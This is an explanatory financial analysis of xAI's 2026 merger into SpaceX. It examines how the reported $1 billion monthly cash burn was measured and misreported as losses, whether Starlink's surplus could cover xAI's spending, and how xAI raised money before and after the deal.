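# xAI's cash burn as a financial motive for its merger into SpaceX

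## The two companies, the merger and how cash burn is measured

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, the rocket and satellite-internet company that Elon Musk founded and runs, acquired xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. SpaceX paid in its own shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk's stated reason was to put AI data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Many observers thought the motive was simply that xAI needed money. xAI "burns $1 billion a month", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026), and Bloomberg headlined its article *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

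The question is whether xAI's need for cash was a reason for the merger and, if so, how strong a one. The shortage and the motive need separate evidence, because Musk could have merged the companies for another reason even if xAI was short of money.

### SpaceX and xAI

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. In 2008 it became the first private company to put a liquid-fueled rocket into orbit, and in December 2015 it landed a Falcon 9's booster, the rocket's large first stage, after an orbital launch. Reusing boosters made flights cheap enough for SpaceX to become its own main customer. The company's own payloads flew on 122 of its 165 Falcon launches in 2025, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June 2026 share listing.

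Those payloads were mainly satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, which opened to customers in 2020 and had about 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026. SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, had revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025. The Space segment, which sells launches, had revenue of $4.1 billion and spent $3 billion that year on research and development for Starship, a larger and fully reusable rocket.

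xAI is much younger. It began operating in March 2023 and released the first version of Grok, its family of language models, that November. To train Grok it built Colossus, a data center in the shell of an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had the first cluster of chips running in 122 days. Colossus II followed, on sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. By the end of March 2026 the chips in the two complexes could draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

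In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network that Musk had acquired as Twitter in October 2022. That deal was also a share swap, and it valued X at $33 billion. X gave xAI advertising and subscription revenue, a live stream of posts and a ready audience for Grok. It also came with billions of dollars of debt from Musk's purchase of Twitter. SpaceX has since renamed the AI company twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, but it was called xAI when the merger happened, and most accounts of the merger use that name.

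Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X, so the buyer and seller were not independent of each other in either the 2025 deal or the 2026 one. He had combined related companies before. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* mentions Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase in 2016 of SolarCity, an indebted solar company with close ties to Musk. That purchase drew legal scrutiny.

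### The terms of the deal

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* gives the prices behind the ratio as $75.46 for an xAI share and $526.59 for a SpaceX share. Dividing one by the other gives 0.1433, so the reported figures agree. The check also clears up a slip in the early coverage. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, attached the $526.59 to xAI's shares, which would have made xAI worth about $1.7 trillion, more than the company buying it. (SpaceX split its shares five for one in May 2026, so $526.59 corresponds to about $105 in later share prices.)

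Eligible staff could take $75.46 a share in cash. Everyone else received stock, and at the headline valuations xAI's owners got a fifth of the combined company. The deal set a record for any merger or acquisition, passing Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of Mannesmann in 2000, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

The merger valued xAI's shares at $75.46, the price in its Series E, its latest round of private fundraising, but set a new price for SpaceX's shares. The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* gives SpaceX's previous price as $421, the target in a sale of existing shares in December 2025, when the company was valued at $800 billion. The new price was a quarter higher. At $421, each xAI share would have been exchanged for about 0.179 of a SpaceX share, and xAI's owners would have held about 24% of the combined company instead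 of 20%.

That is only weak evidence against the crudest version of the rescue theory, in which Musk set the ratio to favor xAI's investors at the expense of SpaceX's. The $75.46 price may have been too high to begin with. Neither company had a public share price, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) notes that the valuations came without fairness opinions, in which an investment bank tells shareholders in writing whether a price is reasonable. Semafor called the headline figures "essentially, made up", since Musk controlled the shareholder base that set them. In a share swap, only the ratio matters to the owners, so doubling both valuations would leave everyone's stake unchanged.

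SpaceX paid xAI's owners in new shares, so the merger itself put no cash into xAI. According to TaxProf Blog, reports describe a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer creates a new company that merges into the target, and the target survives as the buyer's subsidiary. The target's contracts and debts normally stay in place. If the deal relieved a shortage of cash, it did so by giving xAI a parent with money in the bank, earnings from Starlink and easier access to lenders and investors.

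### Burning cash and losing money

A hypothetical AI company has $24 billion in the bank. Each year it earns $1 billion from customers and spends $3 billion on wages, electricity and other running costs. On its first day it also buys $10 billion of chips, which it expects to last five years. It buys no more chips in the second year.

| $ billion | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 1 |
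| Running costs | 3 | 3 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −2 | −2 |
| Depreciation of the chips | 2 | 2 |
| Operating loss | 4 | 4 |
| Capital expenditure | 10 | 0 |
| Cash burn | 12 | 2 |
| Cash left at year's end | 12 | 10 |

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If a company pays $10 billion upfront for chips it expects to last five years, its cash falls by $10 billion immediately. Accountants spread the price over those five years, adding $2 billion to the company's loss each year. This annual charge, called depreciation, continues in years two to five even though the company pays nothing more for the chips.

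A company has an operating loss when its operating costs, including depreciation, exceed its revenue. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) leaves depreciation out. The adjusted version that SpaceX publishes for each segment also leaves out share-based pay, restructuring charges and impairment, which is a write-down of assets that have lost value. It gives a rough idea of whether the daily business pays for itself, ignoring the cost of equipment. Cash burn is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what its business brings in, and it includes the full price of equipment when the company pays for it.

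In its first year, the hypothetical company burns $12 billion in cash, or $1 billion a month. Its operating loss is $4 billion, or about $333 million a month, so a reporter who wrote that it "loses $1 billion a month" would overstate the loss threefold. In its second year, the company still loses about $333 million a month but burns only about $167 million. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how much equipment the company bought, when it paid and how quickly it writes the equipment off.

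Runway is how long a company's cash will last at a given rate of burn. The invented company ends its first year with $12 billion, enough for one more year at the same rate, or six years if it stops buying chips. A fast-growing AI developer's runway therefore depends heavily on how many chips its managers decide to buy. They can lengthen it by cancelling orders, at the risk of falling behind. A short runway puts pressure on a company to find money, but does not mean it is insolvent.

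Different measures can give very different results for the same period. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which contains xAI and X, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but a positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Neither figure shows what the segment paid for new chips. Depreciation also spreads the cost of past purchases over later quarters. The segment's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.5 billion larger than a year earlier, and more than half of the increase came from $908 million of extra depreciation on AI chips.

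The pace of that depreciation depends on an estimate of how long the equipment will stay useful. SpaceX writes off servers over five to six years and data center infrastructure over 20 to 25. If newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive after three years, the losses reported in the early years will have been too small. Cash burn does not depend on this estimate, so it is a better measure than reported losses of whether a company needs money soon.

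Cash burn is harder to find for xAI than for the invented company. Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, SpaceX accounted for their mergers as a reorganization within one group, as required under accounting rules. It recast its past accounts as if the three had been together throughout the years shown, starting in 2023, and it does not publish separate statements for xAI and X. The recast accounts carry xAI's assets at their old book values, so the $250 billion price does not appear as a new asset. They also include X in the AI segment for years before xAI owned it, so a press figure for xAI alone may cover less than the segment does.

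The prospectus gives capital expenditure and adjusted EBITDA for each segment. Subtracting the second from the first gives a cash shortfall, which is an estimate of the segment's cash burn. For the invented company in year one, the shortfall is $10 billion minus −$2 billion, or $12 billion. That figure is exact because the example leaves out several complications that affect the real segment. Adjusted EBITDA excludes interest on debt and restructuring payments, such as the settlements with former Twitter employees, although both use cash. Leasing chips instead of buying them also replaces one large payment with smaller ones spread over years.

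The capital expenditure figures count spending when cash is paid. Their total across the three segments for 2025, $20.7 billion, matches the equipment purchases in SpaceX's cash flow statement. At the end of that year, SpaceX as a whole had another $7.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for. The estimate is therefore precise enough to distinguish $1 billion a month from $300 million, but not $1.0 billion from $1.2 billion.

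### Why the spending comes before the revenue

A developer of leading AI models has to pay for most of its equipment before it has anything to sell. It needs a building, chips to fill it, and enough electricity and cooling to run them. It then trains the model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numerical values to fit the training data. A developer can rent computing capacity from a cloud company instead of buying the equipment, but the rent is still due before the model brings in any revenue.

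Electricity alone can be a large investment. SpaceX says it usually takes about two years to bring a 100-megawatt data center online on undeveloped land. xAI was much faster, partly because it did not wait for grid power. It started both Colossus sites almost entirely on generation equipment it had installed itself, with large batteries to steady the supply. Building this way means spending more money early, because the company buys generating equipment as well as computers, and buys both sooner than a slower rival would.

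Spending continues after a model is released. Each answer to a user takes computing power, and models that work through many steps before replying take more, so a popular product needs more chips. Competitors also release better models, so the developer has to start training its next one. SpaceX told prospective shareholders that the ability to add computing capacity quickly would decide who leads in AI. It had an incentive to argue this because it was selling shares to pay for such capacity, but xAI had been acting on the same belief since it built Colossus. SpaceX also warned in the prospectus of "a multi-year investment horizon" before the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA, which excludes the price of the chips, would stay positive.

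The owner of a finished data center can earn money sooner by renting its chips to someone else. Such contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, and they explain much of the positive adjusted EBITDA that quarter. But xAI had to find the money for the chips and install them before it could rent them out.

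## How the figure of $1 billion a month was reported

The figure dates from June 2025, eight months before the merger. Morgan Stanley was then selling $5 billion of debt for xAI and showed the company's financial information to investors who would commit at least $50 million. Bloomberg obtained some of that information and published it in two stages.

The first report covered the first quarter of 2025, when xAI had revenue of $52 million and an EBITDA loss of $341 million, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI expects annual earnings over US$13 billion by 2029, Bloomberg reports*. The company had spent $2.6 billion on capital expenditure and planned to put another $18 billion into data centers. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *xAI Forecasts $13 Billion in Annual Earnings by 2029*, adds that xAI's operations used $220 million of cash. If xAI spent all of the $2.6 billion in that quarter, it used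 about $2.8 billion in total, or $940 million a month. Neither article gives a date for the capital spending, so this is only a rough check on the later figure of $1 billion a month.

Less than two weeks later, Arroyo and Shah (2025), in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt*, reported that xAI was burning $1 billion a month, citing people briefed on the company's finances. xAI's own forecast was that it would burn about $13 billion in 2025, or $1.08 billion a month. Arroyo and Shah describe the $13 billion as levered cash flow, which normally means the cash left after a company has covered its running costs, bought its equipment and made its debt payments.

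xAI had little money in reserve. It had raised $14 billion from shareholders since 2023, but only about $4 billion of that remained at the start of 2025, and it expected to have spent nearly all of it by the end of June. It was raising $9.3 billion in debt and equity and planned to spend more than half of that within three months. It was also counting on a $650 million rebate from a manufacturer. On these figures, xAI's runway in June 2025 was a matter of weeks unless the new money arrived.

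Musk replied on X that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense", but Arroyo and Shah quote no alternative figure from him. There are good reasons to trust the order of magnitude. Some lenders had hesitated over the original terms, and xAI gave selected investors more detailed accounts that week to answer their questions. A company that wants to borrow has an interest in making its burn look small, so xAI is unlikely to have exaggerated it. But the $13 billion forecast depended on xAI's plans, and the company could have burned less by building more slowly.

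### The internal documents of January 2026

By January 2026, less than a month before the merger, Bloomberg had actual results. Arroyo, in *Musk’s xAI reports wider quarterly loss, plans to power Optimus*, drew on internal documents and on people who knew about a call between xAI's executives and its investors. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss of $1.46 billion. A net loss also includes interest, taxes and gains or losses outside the daily business. xAI spent $7.8 billion in cash from January to September.

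The $7.8 billion averages about $0.87 billion a month over nine months, which fits what Arroyo's sources said, that xAI was spending "under $1 billion per month". At that rate, the total for a full year would be $10.4 billion, a fifth below the June forecast.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, however. Arroyo first writes that xAI "spent $7.8 billion in cash" and later that it used almost $8 billion "on investments". In a cash flow statement, investment is mainly the purchase of equipment, and operating costs appear separately. If the $7.8 billion covers only investment, adding xAI's $2.4 billion EBITDA loss for the nine months would bring the total to about $10.2 billion, or $1.1 billion a month, close to the June forecast. SpaceX's audited accounts are nearer to this higher estimate. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the AI segment's cash outflow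 for 2025 at $14 billion, although that includes X and the year's last quarter.

News outlets also disagree about how fast the net loss was growing. RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*, a Reuters story, compares the September quarter with a loss of $1 billion "in the previous three months", which would be the second quarter. Arroyo's own text and Malik's *OpenAI Isn’t Alone* (2026) both give $1 billion as the loss for the first quarter. Reuters was summarizing Bloomberg and could not verify the figures, so the first quarter is almost certainly right. The net loss therefore grew by 46% over two quarters, not one.

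xAI was missing the targets it had given investors in June. It had forecast an EBITDA loss of $2.2 billion for the whole year and passed that within nine months. It had hoped for $500 million of revenue and had taken in $208 million by the end of September, so it needed $292 million in the last quarter, almost three times what it had just earned in the third. (The first of the June reports had mentioned $1 billion of revenue "by the end of this year", perhaps meaning an annual rate.) The trend was better than the totals. Revenue had roughly doubled in a quarter, and gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, had risen from $14 million to $63 million. Executives told investors that the year-end results, which they had not yet released, were positive.

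On the call, the executives signaled that xAI had the resources to keep spending aggressively, and company documents described the rapid growth of AI as "escape velocity". Jon Shulkin, the chief revenue officer, and others said the main task was to quickly build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and other software. Those products would feed into "Macrohard", Musk's name for a software company run entirely by AI, and would eventually control Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Arroyo's account of the call does not mention data centers in orbit, which Musk gave weeks later as the reason for the merger. This may suggest that the orbital plan was not yet central to xAI's spending, but it is weak evidence because people describing a private call may leave things out.

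Executives have reason to sound confident when talking to their own investors, but xAI had just raised $20 billion, which Arroyo expected to last "the next year or more". Its position in January 2026 was therefore very different from June 2025. It was still spending heavily, but it was not about to run out of cash unless it planned to spend much faster.

xAI did not engage with the numbers in public. A representative declined to comment to Bloomberg, and when Reuters asked, xAI answered "Legacy Media Lies". That looks like a denial, but it was an automatic reply. Reuters had received the same words when it asked about sexualized images of children made with Grok, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, and IO+ reports that the news agency AFP got them too. The message is no evidence either way about the accounts.

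### How a cash figure became a monthly loss

When SpaceX announced the merger on February 2, most journalists used the figure of $1 billion a month as a quick measure of xAI's finances. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic*, a syndicated Bloomberg analysis, puts spending on data centers, chips and other investments at "nearly $1 billion a month". Tech Brew's *Mergers and X-quisitions* (2026) gives about $1 billion and names no source. The Decoder credits Bloomberg with "roughly $1 billion every month" and suggests in a subheading that the burn rate "likely tells the real story" of the deal. Semafor took its unqualified figure of $1 billion from the *Financial Times*.

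Rounding $0.87 billion a month up to $1 billion adds about $1.6 billion a year, which matters little here, and the rounded figure may even be more accurate. The repetition is more misleading than the rounding, because a reader who sees the same number in four places could easily take it for four separate findings, when at least two of the reports go back to Bloomberg. The *Financial Times* may have had its own sources, but Semafor's summary does not identify them.

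Some writers also turned the burn into a loss. Gülen (2026), in *Analysts label SpaceX-xAI merger as an “instant bailout” for Musk’s AI firm*, wrote that xAI "loses roughly $1 billion per month", and in the next paragraph gave the net loss of $1.46 billion for a quarter, which is less than half that rate. The mistake was already common in June 2025. Heise's *One billion US dollars per month* reported a monthly loss of $1 billion, and the $13 billion of expected cash burn became "losses" in the headline of The Decoder's *xAI expects $13 billion losses in 2025 with just $500 million revenue*. Arroyo and Shah had invited the confusion by writing about xAI's "huge losses" in an article about cash. Converted to monthly rates, the leaked figures differ widely:

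| Leaked figure | Period | Total, $ billion | Per month, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash burn (forecast) | 2025 | 13 | 1.08 |
| Cash spent | January–September 2025 | 7.8 | 0.87 |
| Net loss | July–September 2025 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| Operating loss | July–September 2025 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| EBITDA loss | January–September 2025 | 2.4 | 0.27 |

xAI spent most of the $1 billion a month on chips, buildings and power equipment that it could use, rent out or borrow against, and SpaceX acquired those assets along with the bills. Reporting the full amount as a loss misrepresents the merger by implying that xAI had nothing to show for the money.

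### How far the leaked figures can be trusted

It is unclear which businesses the leaked figures cover. Fortune (2025) reported that the borrower in the June 2025 debt sale was one part of XAI Holdings, the parent company of both xAI and X. The $107 million of revenue in the documents must exclude X, although Malik describes the January figures as covering both businesses. According to Fortune, the research firm Emarketer expected X to sell $2.26 billion of advertising in 2025, or about $565 million in an average quarter, which is more than five times the revenue in the documents.

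X had also told its own lenders that it earned nearly $1.5 billion a year in EBITDA. If the burn figure excludes X as well, X's earnings could have covered part of xAI's spending after X paid the interest on its own debts.

Malik gives xAI's operating loss for the September quarter as $922 million, $538 million less than its net loss. Interest would normally explain much of such a gap, but $538 million a quarter would mean a rate of 43% a year on xAI's corporate debt of about $5 billion. The gap must include some other cost, perhaps interest on X's debt or a fall in the value of something xAI owned.

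The EBITDA losses are also hard to reconcile with the operating losses. Subtracting the first quarter's EBITDA loss of $341 million from the nine-month total leaves about $2.1 billion for the second and third quarters. Malik's figures imply operating losses of only about $1.8 billion for the same six months, if the 7% increase he reports is over the previous quarter. An EBITDA loss should normally be smaller than an operating loss, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation. xAI may have included losses from outside its daily business in EBITDA, or the June and January figures may follow different definitions, but an outsider cannot tell without the full accounts.

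Leasing chips could make xAI's cash burn look smaller than its real commitments. xAI had worked with the investment firms Valor Equity Partners and Apollo Global Management on a special purpose vehicle to buy Nvidia chips. A special purpose vehicle is a separate company that holds particular assets and the debt that paid for them. If the vehicle buys the chips and xAI rents them, xAI's burn includes only the rent. Arroyo reports that xAI expected to do more such deals soon, but does not explain how they are counted in the $7.8 billion.

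The articles also do not state whether an outside accountant had audited any of these numbers. A large error is still unlikely, because the June forecast and the January results reached Bloomberg seven months apart and both put xAI's cash spending at roughly $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion a month. The leaks are also direct evidence that xAI disclosed its expected burn to prospective lenders in June 2025 and its results to shareholders before the merger. The investors who received those figures therefore knew the scale of the spending well before SpaceX took it on.

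## Whether Starlink's earnings could cover xAI's spending

In February 2026, the usual account of how SpaceX would help xAI was that SpaceX's profits would cover xAI's losses. An article from The Verge, which The Verge Today republished, said that "SpaceX is profitable, and xAI is not" and compared xAI's burn of about $1 billion a month with SpaceX's 2025 profit of about $8 billion. On those figures the arrangement looks almost affordable, because SpaceX's profit would cover two-thirds of xAI's annual burn of about $12 billion.

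The $8 billion profit figure came from Reuters, which published it days before the merger and cited two people familiar with SpaceX's results. The story, which also ran in The Sunday Guardian, put revenue at $15 billion to $16 billion. As Oninvest's *Reuters: Musk's SpaceX has $8 billion in profits in 2025* explains, the $8 billion was EBITDA, so it left out the cost of rockets, launch sites and satellites. The Indian investment magazine DSIJ mistakenly called it operating profit.

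SpaceX's prospectus shows that Reuters' sources were about right. The Space and Connectivity segments, which together roughly match SpaceX before the merger, had 2025 revenue of $15.5 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $7.8 billion. Their operating income was $3.8 billion, less than half of DSIJ's figure. They also spent $8.0 billion on equipment, slightly more than their adjusted EBITDA, so SpaceX was profitable before it took on xAI but had no spare cash.

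### Where Starlink's cash went

Starlink produced a surplus in 2025. The Connectivity segment had revenue of $11,387 million and operating income of $4,423 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. Its adjusted EBITDA of $7,168 million exceeded its capital expenditure of $4,178 million, mostly for satellites and ground equipment, by $2,990 million. This surplus was smaller than the operating income because SpaceX was enlarging the network and spent far more on new equipment than the $2,376 million it recorded as depreciation.

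SpaceX has to repeat much of this spending. It expects a broadband satellite to last five years, so a network of 9,600 satellites needs about 1,900 replacements a year to stay the same size.

The Space segment's shortfall was slightly larger than Starlink's surplus. Its adjusted EBITDA was $653 million, after $3,004 million of research and development for Starship, and its capital expenditure was $3,832 million, which left a shortfall of $3,179 million. Capital expenditure had risen by $1.8 billion in a year, an increase SpaceX attributes mainly to launch sites for Starship. Space and Starlink had a combined shortfall of $189 million, compared with nearly $14 billion for the AI segment.

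| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity: adjusted EBITDA | 1,602 | 3,849 | 7,168 | 2,087 |
| Connectivity: capital expenditure | 2,455 | 3,498 | 4,178 | 1,332 |
| **Connectivity: surplus or shortfall** | −853 | 351 | 2,990 | 755 |
| Space: adjusted EBITDA | 997 | 1,154 | 653 | −351 |
| Space: capital expenditure | 1,497 | 2,032 | 3,832 | 1,052 |
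| **Space: shortfall** | −500 | −878 | −3,179 | −1,403 |
| **Space and Connectivity together** | −1,353 | −527 | −189 | −648 |
| AI: surplus or shortfall | 759 | −5,286 | −13,964 | −8,332 |
| All three segments | −594 | −5,813 | −14,153 | −8,980 |
| Free cash flow, from the cash flow statements | 105 | −5,387 | −14,121 | −9,067 |

The gap widened in the first quarter of 2026, when the merger took place. Starlink's surplus for those three months would have covered about eight days of the AI segment's shortfall, even if SpaceX had spent none of it on rockets.

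The combined figure for Space and Connectivity is more reliable than either segment's figure alone, because SpaceX launches Starlink's satellites at cost and adds that cost to their book value. An independent Starlink would also pay the launch company's profit margin, which would reduce both Starlink's surplus and the Space segment's shortfall.

BNN Bloomberg's *At SpaceX, AI is burning the cash that Starlink earns* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Starlink's operating income as "easily covering" the loss in the space division. That is true of operating income, since the Space segment's operating loss was only $657 million, but not of cash. The headline is also only one way to describe where the money went. Starlink's surplus can be counted as paying for about a fifth of the AI segment's shortfall while investors paid for Starship, or as going to Starship while investors paid for nearly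 all the chips. Either way, the three businesses together needed about $14 billion more in 2025 than they generated.

### How well the estimate holds up

Free cash flow is cash burn with the sign reversed. It is available only for SpaceX as a whole, but it can be used to check the estimate made by adding up the segments. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) gives it as −$14.12 billion for 2025, within about $30 million of that estimate. For the first quarter of 2026, the two figures differ by $87 million.

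The close match in 2025 is partly luck. The method was off by $426 million in 2024 and by about $1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Adjusted EBITDA excludes both the $1,476 million of interest the company paid in 2025 and a $1,929 million increase in money customers had paid in advance. These nearly cancel in the total, but they probably belong to different segments. Most of the company's debt came from X and xAI, while SpaceX mentions airlines and other aviation customers as a source of the advance payments.

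The estimate may therefore understate the older businesses' cash flow. If all the advance payments came from Space and Connectivity customers, the two segments had a surplus of about $1.7 billion in 2025 instead of a small deficit. That would still have covered only an eighth of the AI segment's shortfall.

### Could SpaceX have freed more cash?

SpaceX could have slowed Starship's development. It states that the timing of its investments "is not fixed" and that it sped Starship up in 2025. If it had instead stopped all Starship research that year and bought no equipment for rockets or launch sites, adding back those amounts ($3.0 billion and $3.8 billion) would give Space and Connectivity a surplus of about $6.6 billion, still less than half of what the AI segment needed. Even that estimate is too high, because the Falcon rockets that launch Starlink's satellites also need equipment, and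 some of the research expense is depreciation and share-based pay, which adjusted EBITDA already excludes.

Cancelling Starship would also have hurt Starlink. ION Analytics reports that the service is at or very near capacity, so it needs more satellites to keep growing. SpaceX plans to launch its larger V3 satellites on Starship, up to 60 at a time, and expects each launch to add 20 times the download capacity of a Falcon 9 launch. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that delays to the new version of Starship could hold back long-term growth, according to Euronews (2026). The orbital data centers that Musk gave as the reason for the merger also depend on Starship.

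Even if Starlink's earnings had doubled after 2025, they would have covered only half of the AI segment's shortfall from that year. Starlink was growing fast, so its 2025 surplus may understate what it could soon contribute. Its adjusted EBITDA rose by 86% that year, and its cash position improved by more than $2.6 billion. If adjusted EBITDA had then doubled with no increase in capital expenditure, and the Space segment's shortfall had stayed the same, SpaceX would have had about $7.0 billion left over for the AI segment. But the AI segment's needs were growing faster than Starlink's earnings.

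The early figures for 2026 were weaker than this scenario. Starlink's subscribers had doubled in a year, but the segment's revenue grew by only 32%. Average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $81 in 2025, and then to $66 in the first quarter of 2026, as SpaceX expanded abroad and introduced cheaper plans. SpaceX expects it to keep falling for the next few years, but expects a larger network and cheaper satellites and terminals to make up for the decline. The segment's first-quarter adjusted EBITDA rose 29% from a year earlier, but its capital expenditure rose 64%, so its surplus fell from $804 million to $755 million.

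SpaceX had also agreed in September 2025 to buy radio spectrum from the telecommunications company EchoStar, mainly to improve Starlink's service to mobile phones. After an amendment in November, the price was about $19.6 billion. SpaceX would pay up to $8.5 billion of this in cash or by paying off EchoStar's debts, and the rest in shares. The $8.5 billion is almost three years of Starlink's surplus at the 2025 rate, and the table doesn't include it.

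Starlink could at least have kept xAI and X operating. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA in 2025 was −$1,237 million. Adding all of the company's interest payments brings the total to about $2.7 billion, just under Starlink's surplus. SpaceX would have had to find other money for Starship, and xAI would have had to stop buying chips and find a way to pay for those it had already received. On these figures, Starlink's earnings offered some insurance against xAI's collapse but could not pay for its expansion.

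### Borrowing against Starlink

A business can support a loan without having spare cash. Lenders often cap debt at a multiple of EBITDA, reasoning that a borrower in trouble can stop buying equipment and use its earnings to repay them. The $20 billion bridge loan that SpaceX took out in March 2026, a month after the merger, requires it to keep its debt, minus most of its cash, at or below 3.75 times EBITDA. The loan agreement also bars SpaceX from selling Starlink's assets outside the group.

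If the loan agreement's limit on net debt, a multiple of EBITDA, were applied to the Connectivity segment alone, the segment's 2025 results would support about $27 billion of net debt, nine times its surplus for the year. This is only an illustration, because the agreement has its own definition of EBITDA and the limit covers the whole company. The AI segment could not have supported any net debt under the same rule, because its adjusted EBITDA was negative. The merger gave xAI access to borrowing based on Starlink's earnings, including earnings that SpaceX had already spent on satellites and rockets.

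SpaceX's earnings could also help it raise money by selling shares. Reuters reported in January 2026 that SpaceX's latest results had led some banks to estimate it could raise more than $50 billion at a valuation above $1.5 trillion. That valuation is almost 190 times the reported EBITDA of $8 billion, so investors would have been paying mostly for expected growth. The $50 billion is about 17 times Starlink's 2025 surplus and more than three times the AI segment's shortfall that year. Semafor summarized a column by Bloomberg's Matt Levine that described the merger as a possible move toward "steady cash flows and conservative capital" for AI.

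SpaceX had used this approach before on a smaller scale. It says it paid for Starlink's development partly from launch earnings and partly by selling shares. In the 24 years after its founding, it raised a little over $9 billion in equity for rockets and Starlink combined, about two-thirds of what the AI segment needed in 2025 alone.

A change to the chief financial officer's pay suggests that SpaceX's directors expected heavy spending. Bret Johnsen held 4 million stock options that depended on free cash flow exceeding a baseline. In January 2026, shortly before the merger, SpaceX changed the test to adjusted EBITDA, with a batch of options for every $10 billion earned from 2025 through 2029. Under the new test, buying more chips doesn't make the options harder to earn. The timing fits a plan to take on xAI's costs, but a decision to spend more on Starship would explain the change equally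 well.

In June 2026 three rating agencies judged SpaceX's debt to be investment grade, meaning they saw at most a moderate risk of default. They based their ratings on the launch business, Starlink's recurring revenue and SpaceX's access to cash, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). S&P considered the space and connectivity businesses strong and the AI segment a source of uncertainty, Singh reported for Reuters. By then SpaceX had sold shares to the public and held about $100 billion in cash, so the ratings only partly reflect Starlink's value to lenders. The March loan came before the share sale, but its terms required SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds of any such sale, so those lenders were not relying on Starlink alone either.

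All three agencies treated the negative free cash flow as "elective growth investment", according to Asianet Newsable. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reported that Fitch expected SpaceX to postpone discretionary spending if it could not raise money easily. This weakens any claim that xAI's bills were unavoidable. It also means the pace of expansion depended on how willing investors and lenders were to provide more money.

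Starlink's existing earnings can support only part of the borrowing that S&P expects. The agency forecast that SpaceX would burn cash until 2030 and that its debt, adjusted for cash and leases, would rise from almost nothing to $132 billion in 2028. Under a limit of 3.75 times EBITDA, that much debt would require about $35 billion of EBITDA a year, more than five times what the whole company earned in 2025.

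## How xAI raised money before and after the merger

SpaceX's older businesses had no cash to spare, so investors and lenders funded nearly all of xAI's growth before and after the merger. Until February 2026 they backed xAI alone, or xAI with X. After that they backed the whole of SpaceX, and most offered much better terms.

### Share sales up to January 2026

xAI sold five series of preferred shares, a type of stock whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. The prices and sums below come from SpaceX's prospectus.

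| Series | Period of sale | Price per xAI share, $ | Sum, $ billion | Valuation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | By end of 2024 | 1.00 | 1.0 | – |
| B | 2024 | 11.97 | 7.0 | 24 |
| C | 2024 | 21.65 | 6.0 | about 50 |
| D | 2025 | 36.56 | 6.4 | about 110 |
| E | Late 2025 to January 2026 | 75.46 | 19.4 | 250 |

xAI announced Series B in May 2024 at a valuation of $24 billion. The valuations for Series C and D are estimates, made by multiplying the share price by the approximate number of shares. Part of the jump before Series D came from the purchase of X, which added a second business and many new shares. The price per share is therefore a better guide to investors' enthusiasm, and it rose sixfold from Series B to Series E.

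SpaceX financed xAI before the merger by buying 54.9 million of its Series D shares, which cost about $2 billion at the issue price. It also paid $600 million in 2025 for 11.8 million ordinary xAI shares, but that money went to an existing shareholder, not to xAI.

The Series E round was under way by October 2025, when Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a mix of shares and debt. Verdict put the split at about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. xAI gave no breakdown when it announced the finished round on January 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The prospectus shows that xAI had authorized 265 million Series E shares by the end of 2025, worth $20 billion at $75.46 each, and that it sold $19.4 billion worth before the merger. The $20 billion was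 therefore equity, and the debt for chips was additional.

xAI had originally aimed for $15 billion, according to its announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026). The buyers included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia, which also sells xAI its chips. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, adds $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi AI company, and about $2 billion from Tesla.

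Tesla had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, but the purchase needed regulatory approval, which came only after the merger. On March 12, 2026, SpaceX gave Tesla 3.8 million of its own shares for the $2 billion.

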